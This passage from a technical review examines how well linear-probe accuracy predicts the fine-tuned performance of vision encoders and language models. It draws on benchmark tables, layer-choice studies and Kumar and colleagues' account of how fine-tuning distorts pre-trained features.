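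The best method also depended on the task. On the hardest dataset, CMC was best at naming objects and estimating which way they faced, rotation prediction was best at dividing an image into objects, and AMDIM was best at estimating depth. A probe for object names gives only one ranking of the methods, so it could not have been right for all four tasks.

### From recognition to detection and segmentation

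Newell and Deng's task comparison covers only four methods. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) tested 14 ResNet-50 encoders on 40 tasks to see how well linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet predicts results elsewhere. All the encoders were pre-trained on ImageNet, 13 without labels and one with labels.

Ericsson and colleagues report these Pearson correlations, using the logits of any scores that are percentages. They used both frozen and fine-tuned encoders for only two kinds of task.

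| Target task | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition with many labels | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Recognition with few labels, familiar kinds of photograph | 0.83 | – |
| Recognition with few labels, crops, satellite and medical images | 0.61 | – |
| Object detection | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Surface angles in indoor scenes | 0.43 | – |
| Segmentation | – | 0.19 |

The fall from 0.93 to 0.19 reflects a change in both the task and the training method, because the first figure comes from frozen encoders and the last from fine-tuned ones. But the correlation also falls within each method, from 0.93 for recognition to 0.43 for surface angles with frozen encoders, and from 0.86 to 0.19 for segmentation with fine-tuned ones. For object detection, the "frozen" encoder was only partly frozen, because its last block could still train.

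In both few-label rows, a classifier assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, without any fine-tuning. These rows therefore show that the source probe predicts other uses of frozen features less well when the images are unfamiliar, with no correlation on photographs of skin lesions.

With only 14 encoders, the correlation coefficients are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.95 for fine-tuned recognition and −0.24 to 0.73 for fine-tuned detection. For PIRL, MoCo v2 and InfoMin, letting all the layers train lowered the detector's average precision by 4.8 to 9.0 points. Every encoder had the same learning rate, which may have suited these three badly. Without them, the correlation for fine-tuned detection rises from 0.33 to about 0.61. The second figure is optimistic because the three were excluded after their results were known, but the increase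 suggests that the fine-tuning recipe caused part of the disagreement between linear-probe accuracy and detection performance.

Similarly, MoCo v2 scored lower with fine-tuning than with a linear probe on six of the 11 recognition datasets. Ericsson and colleagues searched over learning rates, weight decay and image augmentation for those tasks.

In their recognition results, ranking the 13 encoders trained without labels by average target-probe accuracy on the 11 datasets puts 17 of the 78 pairs in a different order than ranking them by average fine-tuned accuracy. Ranking them by probe accuracy on ImageNet, the source dataset, puts 15 pairs in a different order. The target probes took extra work and did not predict the order better here, though a difference of two pairs means little.

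The encoder PCL-v1 causes several of the target probe's errors. It ranks last of the 13 encoders on average target-probe accuracy but eighth after fine-tuning. On Cars, its probe accuracy is 12.9%, compared with 29.0% for InsDis, an earlier contrastive method, but after fine-tuning PCL-v1 reaches 73.2% and InsDis 61.6%. PCL-v1 also has the best segmentation score of all 14 encoders. A linear probe on its final features captures little of what it learned that helps with these tasks.

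Both probes work well at the top of the recognition ranking. DeepCluster-v2 has the highest average accuracy both on the target probe and after fine-tuning, where it reaches 85.6%. Selecting by the ImageNet probe would instead give SwAV, whose fine-tuned average is only 0.2 points lower. For segmentation, selecting by ImageNet score would give the label-trained encoder, which has the second-lowest overlap with the true regions.

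### Newer encoders on satellite and medical images

These studies tested encoders from 2020 or earlier. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran both procedures on current encoders, using satellite images of airports, power plants, data centres and other infrastructure. Each image covers 600 by 600 metres at ten metres per pixel, so many of the sites are hard to tell apart.

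The main score is macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right. Macro F1 averages the ten class scores equally, while weighted F1 gives common classes more weight. The table gives percentage scores for six encoders with all the training labels.

| Encoder | Macro F1, probe | Macro F1, fine-tuned | Weighted F1, probe | Weighted F1, fine-tuned |
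|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 37.6 | 57.9 | 41.3 | 62.7 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 30.1 | 53.1 | 33.7 | 58.6 |
| CROMA | 29.1 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| OlmoEarth | 28.1 | 54.0 | 29.6 | 57.3 |
| SatlasPretrain, optical | 24.3 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 60.1 |
| SatlasPretrain, radar | 21.0 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 38.9 |

Fine-tuning raised every score and changed the order of the models. By macro F1, the optical SatlasPretrain encoder moved from fifth to second and CROMA from third to last. Kendall's $\tau$ between the linear-probe and fine-tuned rankings was only 0.20. DINOv3 stayed first, even though it was pre-trained on ordinary web photographs and the others on satellite data. Choosing the model with the highest linear-probe score would therefore still have given the best fine-tuned model.

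The correlation depends heavily on the score. With weighted F1, $\tau$ is 0.60, because SatlasPretrain, CROMA and OlmoEarth are almost tied on the probe, and small differences decide their order. Six encoders give only 15 pairs, so moving one encoder can change $\tau$ a lot. CROMA falls a long way with either score.

It is less clear that the encoders themselves caused these changes. Guthrie and colleagues used one learning rate for all the probes, without a search, but different fine-tuning settings for different encoders. CROMA also received only about half of the 12 colour and infrared bands it expects. SatlasPretrain had an advantage because its pre-training included labels for eight of the ten classes. Fine-tuning may have let it use what it had learned from those labels, which a linear probe could not extract from its frozen features.

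*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders could tell dividing cells from cells that look similar. Doctors count dividing cells to judge how aggressive some tumours are. Encoders adapted with LoRA did better than those with linear probes, and LoRA performed almost as well with a tenth of the training images as with all of them. With LoRA, the most recent encoders also performed nearly as well on unfamiliar types of tumour as on familiar ones.

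The study shows that adapting an encoder with LoRA can raise its scores even when labels are scarce, so a small labelled set is not enough reason to treat the probe's accuracy as the best an encoder can do. The size of these gains doesn't show whether LoRA changes the ranking of the encoders, and a comparison with LoRA doesn't test how well a probe predicts full fine-tuning.

### Why more labels can weaken the prediction

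With more labels, a linear probe can only choose better weights for fixed features, while fine-tuning can also change the features. In VTAB, with 1,000 labels, the encoder trained on all the ImageNet labels has an average accuracy of 57.1% with a linear probe and 65.6% with fine-tuning. With the full training sets, the averages are 73.6% and 89.7%, so the gain from fine-tuning nearly doubles, from 8.5 to 16.1 points. Larger gains leave more room for the encoders' ranking to change between probing and fine-tuning.

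What matters is whether the gains cancel the differences that the probe found. If $p$ is an encoder's probe accuracy, $g$ its gain and $a = p + g$ its fine-tuned accuracy, then across a group of encoders,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,a) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Cov}(p,g).$$

The last term is zero if all the gains are equal. If there are enough labels for every encoder to reach the same accuracy $c$, then $g = c - p$, so the encoders that start lowest gain the most. In that case $\mathrm{Cov}(p,g) = -\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the two terms cancel, and any remaining differences in fine-tuned accuracy are noise.

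On the SmallNORB task of judging a toy's horizontal angle, ten of the 17 encoders reach between 99.7% and 100% after fine-tuning on the full training set of about 36,000 images. Their probe accuracies range from 31.2% to 73.2%. A network with random initial weights reaches 99.9%, so pre-training no longer matters on this task. Choosing the encoder with the worst probe accuracy of the ten would lower fine-tuned accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

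Newell and Deng saw the same convergence in their measure of how many labels pre-training saves, which approached zero as the number of labels grew. Pre-training usually stopped helping while more labels were still improving accuracy. With 100 to 250 labels, freezing some of the early layers improved the results. When labels are that scarce, the fine-tuned network depends more on the pre-trained features, which are also what a probe measures.

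More labels don't always make the probe's ranking worse, though. In VTAB, Kendall's $\tau$ between average probe and fine-tuned accuracy is 0.79 with 1,000 labels and 0.81 with the full training sets. The weakest encoders stay weak on many tasks, which keeps the correlation high. In Infra-Bench, $\tau$ for macro F1 falls from 0.33 with 30% of the labels to 0.20 with all of them, but the drop comes from a single pair of models changing order. The probe's ranking of the SimCLRv2 networks got only slightly worse with more labels.

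The number of labels also affects probe accuracy. On the SmallNORB angle task, the encoder trained on all the ImageNet labels has a probe accuracy of 20.4% with 1,000 labels and 72.0% with the full set. A probe trained on far more labels than will be available for fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure how well the encoder's features work with the smaller number. Someone with 1,000 labelled images should compare encoders on those images, even if a published probe score from a larger set looks more precise.

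## Probes and fine-tuning in language models

Vision probes usually use features from the last layer, but that layer is often a poor choice for text. There is also much less evidence on whether probes rank language models correctly than there is for vision models. Nobody appears to have ranked several current language models with a linear probe, fine-tuned them all and reported how well the two rankings agree. The best recent study compares tasks within one model, so it doesn't test whether probes help in choosing between models.

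### Which token supplies the features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. A linear probe takes one vector per text, so researchers have to choose one token's vector or combine several.

Which token's vector to probe depends on whether the model uses context from both sides of a token or only from the left. BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words, uses both sides, so any token's vector can reflect the whole text. It also has a CLS token that can serve as a summary. Models trained to predict the next word, including most chatbots, use only the left side. Given "The film everyone praised was dull", such a model computes the vector for "praised" without using "dull". Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence, but pre-training shaped that vector to predict what comes next.

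The probe's input is usually the last token's vector, a plain average of the token vectors, or an average that gives later tokens more weight. An average has to leave out padding, the filler tokens that make all the texts in a batch equally long. If the label concerns one thing in the text, the vector for that thing's token may be better. For example, Mehri and Schütze test whether a model encodes which continent Paris is in by using the vector for "Paris". For names with several tokens, they use the vector for the last one.

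When it isn't clear which option is best, researchers can use validation data to choose, as in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of language models trained on DNA.

Probes on text also need a comparison with plain word counts, because some labels depend on a few telltale words. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) classifies questions using Glot500, a multilingual model. In English, a small nonlinear probe on the model's best layer reached 97.3%, compared with 83.6% for a classifier based on word counts. In Arabic, the word-count classifier reached 97.4%, the probe 85.7%, and the fine-tuned model only 74.1%. The Arabic scores are therefore weak evidence of what Glot500 learned, and fine-tuning probably went wrong in that language.

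### Why the last layer need not be the best

A next-word predictor multiplies its last layer's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A linear probe scores classes the same way, so pre-training makes next words linearly separable in the last layer. Other labels may not be separable there. Suppose a positive film review and a negative one both stop at "I saw it last". Both probably continue with "night" or "week", so training pushes their final vectors together, even if a middle layer separates them by sentiment.

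Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks. In nearly every task some earlier layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. In four vision encoders, performance kept improving up to the last layer, and only AIM, which learned to predict image patches in sequence, did best in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next item causes the pattern. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't trained that way and its middle layers also beat its last one. Comparing the last layer with the best of many earlier ones also favours the earlier ones a little, since one of them may win by chance.

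*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* reports smaller gains for nine newer models on 24 text classification tasks. The best layers lay between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. The paper also compares vectors from different points within a layer. The best point was usually just after the second normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector. The table gives average accuracy with three fixed choices:

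| Model | Last layer's output | Output at 60% depth | After normalisation at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

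Moving to 60% depth adds only half a point on average, while also using the normalised vectors adds 2.4. Normalisation may help by stopping a few tokens with very large vectors from dominating the average. The 60% rule came from the same tasks, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

The choice hardly changes the ranking. With the normalised vectors, no two models swap places, though Qwen3 8B catches up with two that led it by 1.3 and 1.5 points. A last-layer probe therefore understates all nine models but still ranks them sensibly.

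According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained specifically to produce text vectors, by contrast, typically score highest in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

### Ranking by prompts and by stored vectors

Generative models can answer questions in words, so people mostly rank them by prompting them and grading the answers. A linear probe can only choose from a fixed list of labels, such as folders for sorting emails. It can't write a program or a proof, and buyers usually want to compare models on those abilities.

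Text-embedding models turn a text into one vector for search, grouping or classification. The standard benchmark for them is MTEB, introduced by Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) with 58 datasets and results for 33 models. Its classification tasks use a linear probe. A logistic regression is trained on the model's embeddings of the training texts for at most 100 iterations, and its accuracy on the embeddings of the test texts is the score.

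Only 12 of the 56 datasets in MTEB's English average are classification tasks. Most of the others compare vectors directly, for example by ranking documents by the angle between their vectors and the query vector. Plain BERT nearly matched MiniLM-L6, a small model fine-tuned for embedding, on classification (61.7 against 63.1) but scored far lower on search (10.6 against 42.0). Comparing vectors directly can't discount irrelevant features, a weakness it shares with nearest neighbours.

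*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The logistic regression now trains on 8 to 16 texts per label, so the score depends heavily on how well a probe generalises from few examples. A lower-scoring model might overtake a higher-scoring one if the probe had thousands of labelled texts. The cap on the regression's training iterations could also penalise models with badly scaled features, as happened to SimSiam.

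The classification score suits people who will train small classifiers on stored vectors, but it wasn't designed to predict the result of fine-tuning.

### Two earlier comparisons

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT and ELMo, an older model that reads text one word at a time. The table gives four of their seven tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

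| Task | ELMo, frozen | BERT, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 79.6 | 84.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| The same, with simpler sentences (SICK-E) | 86.3 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 76.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 84.8 |

On SICK-E, ELMo leads BERT by 1.5 points when both models are frozen but trails by 2.5 after fine-tuning. BERT leads on the other six tasks in both settings, but fine-tuning widens its lead on MRPC from 2.1 points to 10.1. Peters and colleagues suggest that the architecture matters here, because BERT can relate every word in one sentence to every word in the other, which ELMo's one-word-at-a-time design makes hard.

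The frozen scores come from sizeable networks built for each task, not from linear probes. Peters and colleagues fed each network a learned weighted mix of all the layers. When they used ELMo to find names in news text, frozen features with a simple output layer scored 91.9 on the development set. Adding a recurrent network raised this to 95.5, as good as the best fine-tuned result. A linear probe on the same features would probably have made freezing look much worse.

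Fine-tuning BERT improved the scores of logistic regressions fitted to each of its layers. On the two sentence-pair tasks tested, the pre-trained model's scores hardly rose after the fourth layer, so the later layers added little that a linear classifier could use until fine-tuning changed them.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, asked whether probes for simple grammatical properties could predict fine-tuned accuracy on other tasks. They probed every layer of 25 models for seven properties, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is plural. With 12 layers, that gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They then predicted each model's fine-tuned accuracy $a$ from three of these, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$:

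$$\hat a = \theta_0 + \theta_1 s_1 + \theta_2 s_2 + \theta_3 s_3.$$

On six language-understanding tasks, predicting fine-tuned performance from three probe accuracies gave errors 42% to 81% smaller than predicting it from three random numbers. Probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours, while fine-tuning took about 30 GPU hours.

Probe accuracy probably predicts fine-tuned performance less well than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest. For each task, they tried all 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies out of 84 and reported the best, but they did no such search for the random numbers they used as a comparison. With only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by luck. When they repeated the experiment with a third as many training examples for the probes, only two of the 18 chosen accuracies were selected again, fewer than would be expected from a reliable set of predictors.

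Of the 25 models, five were ordinary language models and the other 20 were copies of four of them that Zhu and colleagues had damaged by training them on scrambled text. If the damage lowers both probe and fine-tuned accuracy, it makes fine-tuned accuracy easier to predict, much as adding one very weak encoder raised the correlation among the MAE settings. Someone choosing a model has to compare undamaged ones, and the study included only five.

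### From Paris to crab

Mehri and Schütze's relabelling experiment tests whether linear structure matters for fine-tuning. It uses 70 relations, such as the one linking places like Paris and Tokyo to their continents. For that relation, the experiment replaces "Europe" with "crab" and "Asia" with "zebra". The model learns the new labels for some places without seeing the rule, and the experiment then checks whether it answers "crab" for Munich.

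The model couldn't have learned from pre-training text that Munich goes with "crab", so it can only get this right by using something it already represents about Munich and Paris. The training sentences present the animals as emblems in a novel, so they don't contradict real facts.

Before fine-tuning, a linear probe tests how easily a linear rule can read the original answers, such as "Europe". Some relations have only 25 training subjects, while a language model's vectors have thousands of features, so an ordinary probe could fit almost any labels. Mehri and Schütze therefore reduce each vector $h$ to 16 numbers,

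$$z_k = \frac{v_k^\top(h-\mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,16.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, $v_k$ is the direction with the $k$-th largest variance, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation along that direction. They fixed the number 16 and the penalty strength in advance for every model and relation.

The layer still has to come from the data, and picking it on the subjects that also supply the score would inflate the result. They avoid this with nested cross-validation:

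1. They divide the training subjects into ten parts and set one aside.
2. They split the other nine parts into five folds and use these to find the layer where the probe works best.
3. They fit a new probe at that layer on all nine parts and predict the answers for the part they set aside.
4. They repeat this until each part has been set aside once.

The prediction for each subject comes from a probe whose training and layer selection excluded that subject. The final score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged so that each answer counts equally, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

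They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights for 20 passes over the data. Each fact appeared in four wordings, so each model trained on it 80 times. All 11 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, learned their training subjects perfectly. The test used a fifth wording and the remaining subjects, which had not been used for the probe or fine-tuning.

The correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 mentioned earlier are between this probe's accuracy and the accuracy on the new subjects. Some relations might be easier than others, for example because they have fewer possible answers, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in a large text collection, and recall of the original facts. With these controls, the correlations were 0.70 to 0.82. The result also didn't depend on animals, since labels from 13 other categories gave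 correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 in the one model they tested this on.

Recall was a weaker predictor than probe accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on new subjects was 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for probe accuracy. A model can therefore state a set of facts correctly but fail to generalize from them to new subjects, if a linear probe can't detect what the facts have in common.

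The fine-tuned model's errors are also partly predictable from the probe. Answering "zebra" for Munich, for example, amounts to placing Munich in Asia. The wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. For the original model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors match neither list, so the probe accounts for only some of them.

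### Why this doesn't rank models

These correlations could be perfect within every model and still give no help in choosing between two, as in this invented example with three relations:

| | Probe accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, 60, 80 | 50, 70, 90 |
| Model B | 50, 70, 90 | 40, 60, 80 |

The correlation across relations is 1 within each model, but B has higher probe accuracy on every relation, while A performs better on every relation after fine-tuning. Testing whether probe accuracy predicts how models rank after fine-tuning would require comparing the 11 models on one relation at a time. Mehri and Schütze plot the scores needed for this comparison, but they compute correlations across relations.

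Among recent studies, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether linear-probe accuracy predicts fine-tuned performance. It compares full fine-tuning with training on frozen layers, using models of several sizes, on the task of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. But the "frozen" version also trains the token embeddings, which are the inputs to the first layer, so it isn't strictly a linear probe. The study also covers only one task, and it was designed to measure how much of the ability comes from pre-training, not whether the two methods rank models alike.

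A linear-probe ranking of language models is weak evidence of how they will rank after fine-tuning, at least until someone runs the full comparison. The results from vision suggest that the ranking should be most predictive within one family of models, but applying those results to language models is an extrapolation.

### Predicting benchmark results during training

Developers also want to compare versions of a model during training. Scoring generated answers is slow, especially when the model reasons at length before answering. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the model's internal vectors whether it will answer each question correctly, without generating any answers.

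Researchers first collect several answers to each training question from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and record the share that are correct. They then train a predictor to estimate this share from the vectors the model computes when it reads the question. The table shows results for a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5.

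| Predictor | Average | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's loss | 0.580 | 0.619 | 0.522 |
| Linear | 0.581 | 0.504 | 0.731 |
| Small transformer that reads every layer | 0.789 | 0.783 | 0.801 |

The linear predictor does no better on average than the model's loss, and on GSM8K it is close to guessing. The small transformer does much better. It also works on later checkpoints without retraining: a transformer trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps still scored 0.751 on the final one. Once trained, the transformer cut evaluation time from 47 minutes to three.

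Linear probes can do better on trivia questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on such questions in finished models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted which questions the models would get right more accurately than the models' own stated confidence did, even on sets of knowledge questions not used to train them. Success on a trivia question may depend mostly on whether the model knows the fact, which could be easier for a linear probe to detect than whether a long calculation will be correct.

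Ranking questions within a checkpoint is also different from ranking checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to one checkpoint's weights. The stronger noise lowered the checkpoint's actual average score from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the small transformer predicted a fall from 51.6% to only 45.6%. The small transformer still scored 0.76 at ranking the questions. A developer could use it to spot a badly damaged checkpoint, but it might miss the smaller differences usually found between successive checkpoints.

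## How the fine-tuning recipe and a change of test data alter the comparison

Fine-tuned accuracy depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the regularisation and the output layer's starting weights, and a recipe that suits one encoder can work poorly for another. So when a linear probe and fine-tuning rank two encoders differently, the fine-tuned scores may be misleading. Fine-tuning normally beats a linear probe, but it can do worse on test images unlike the training set.

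### One encoder, several fine-tuned accuracies

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner*, took CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder and changed only how they fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They began with a common recipe and adjusted one setting after another:

| Change, added to those above it | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Common recipe, 100 passes over the data | 82.3 |
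| Learning rate about 50 times lower | 84.3 |
| Average the weights over the course of training | 84.6 |
| Lower learning rates for earlier layers, with a higher one at the top | 85.3 |
| 50 passes instead of 100 | 85.2 |
| Stop blending training images with one another | 85.7 |

Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate is enough to change whether the linear probe appears to predict the better model. CLIP's encoder scores about 12 points higher on the probe than MAE's encoder of the same size, which reaches 83.6% after fine-tuning. With the common recipe, CLIP finishes 1.3 points behind MAE, so the probe appears to have failed. With the lower learning rate, CLIP finishes 0.7 points ahead. MAE's score comes from its developers' own recipe, which Dong and colleagues did not retune, so CLIP's final lead of 2.1 points may be slightly too large.

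The successful changes to the fine-tuning recipe mostly kept the encoder close to its pre-trained weights. Encoders pre-trained to predict pixels gain much more from fine-tuning, so their weights may need to change more. Using the same learning rate for every encoder can therefore bias the comparison.

### Batch normalisation and short training runs

Marks and colleagues fine-tuned all 26 of their encoders with one standard recipe of 100 passes over each full dataset, which is about 500,000 steps on ImageNet but fewer than 20,000 on the bird photographs in CUB. They also tested adding a batch normalisation layer before the output layer during fine-tuning. The extra layer raised MaskFeat's accuracy greatly on datasets with few steps and only a little on those with many. It made little difference to DINO's ResNet-50 on any dataset.

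They attribute this to badly scaled features, which a short run leaves little time to correct. A low fine-tuned score on a small dataset may therefore partly reflect the scale of an encoder's features.

The amount of training data also affects the two scores differently. When Guthrie and colleagues cut the training set of satellite images to 30%, macro F1 fell by a relative 5% to 18% for the probes and 27% for the fine-tuned models.

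### When the test images differ from the training images

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares linear probing with fine-tuning in ten cases where the test data differ from the training data. In one, the model learns from sketches and is tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same things. In another, Living-17, it learns the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and is tested on brown bears and polar bears.

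Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images similar to the training set, compared with 82.9% for the linear probe. On the shifted images, the probe averaged 66.2% and fine-tuning 59.3%. The probe was more accurate on eight of the ten shifted datasets. Fine-tuning was more accurate on the other two, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to match the original data closely.

Most of the probe's lead comes from DomainNet (which includes sketches), ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Without these three datasets, its average lead falls from 6.9 points to 1.2. All three results come from CLIP encoders, so the fine-tuning recipe may again matter. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 81.7% on ImageNet, four points below what Dong and colleagues later got from the same encoder. A gentler recipe might also have done better on the shifted images, but Dong and colleagues'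 ImageNet scores don't show whether it would have.

These averages compare two procedures, not two rankings of encoders. But Kumar and colleagues tested four encoders on Living-17, so their results also allow a small comparison of rankings:

| Encoder | Usual images, probe | Usual images, fine-tuned | Shifted images, probe | Shifted images, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 81.5 |
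| MoCo v2, ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| MoCo v1 | 92 | 96 | 66 | 71 |

The first two encoders keep their ranks in every column. Fine-tuning reverses the order of CLIP's ResNet-50 and MoCo v1 on both kinds of test image, but the change is much larger on shifted images, where CLIP goes from about 13 points ahead to about 4 behind. MoCo v1 is also the only one of the four encoders that does better on shifted images after fine-tuning than with a linear probe. Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of weaker features, which leave more for fine-tuning to improve.

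### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the probe's advantage with a linear model. In a tiny version of it, each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pre-trained model already computes the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so the output layer only has to learn to multiply it by 2. But $x_2$ is 0 in every training example.

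A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns the weight $v = 2$, which gives the correct output for every input. The fine-tuned model predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, and training can change all three weights. Suppose $b_1$ and $b_2$ start at their pre-trained value of 1, and $v$ starts at 0.

1. The gradient for $b_2$ is always zero, because $x_2$ is always 0 in training. So $b_2$ stays at 1.
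2. The weights $v$ and $b_1$ grow together. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1.
3. Training ends when $vb_1 = 2$, which happens at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$.
4. The model now fits the training data perfectly. For an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, however, it predicts 1.25, and the correct output is 2.

Fine-tuning has changed the encoder in the direction that the training data cover but not in the other. The output layer fits only the changed direction. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

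The distortion arises because the output layer has to be learned while the encoder is also changing, and it can occur without large early gradients from a random output layer. In the example, $v$ starts at 0, so the encoder receives no gradient at first, and Kumar and colleagues' proof covers both random and zero starts. Large early gradients can make the distortion worse. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* that without any probing first, the direction in which training pushes the features changes a lot early on.

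### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a linear encoder with $k$ features, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a squared loss. The training inputs must leave more than $k$ directions of the input space uncovered, and the shifted data must vary in every direction. The error on the shifted data, $L$, then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L} \ge \sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

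Here $\sigma$ measures how much the shifted data vary in their least variable direction, and $w_\star$ is the correct overall rule. The term $\cos\theta$ must be positive, which means no combination of the pre-trained features lies entirely within the directions the training data cover. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures the gap between the starting output layer $v_0$ and the ideal one $v_\star$, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between the pre-trained encoder and an ideal one.

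The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound is useful only for good features, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's, provided the training data cover part of every feature direction. Under similar conditions, fine-tuning has the lower error on data like the training set when the features are imperfect.

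Real networks fit this account only partly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of the usual images further than those of the shifted ones, as the theory predicts, but the shifted ones still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. The prediction about early stopping held up better. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the settings and the stopping point, fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the probe.

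### Fitting the probe first

In the two-number example, starting fine-tuning from the probe's weight $v = 2$ solves the problem because the error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a linear probe, using it as the output layer, and then fine-tuning the whole model. This takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

It averaged 85.7% on the usual images and 68.9% on the shifted ones, better than either procedure alone. These are the shifted results outside ImageNet:

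| Training data and test data | Probe | Fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 85.1 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 (new kinds of a known category) | 63.2 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| Sketches, tested on other styles | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |

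In four of the six rows, the combined method beats the probe by at most a point or does slightly worse, so its benefit there comes mostly from avoiding the damage caused by ordinary fine-tuning. On the usual satellite images, it reached 51.8%, against 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. For ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues also searched learning rates ten times lower for the combined method than for ordinary fine-tuning, so the starting layer may not explain all of its advantage there. They report, however, that the comparisons weren't very sensitive to this choice.

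Other ways of preserving the features also helped on Living-17. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the output layer raised accuracy on the shifted images from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalizing changes to the pre-trained weights raised it to 80.0%.

### Later tests of the remedy

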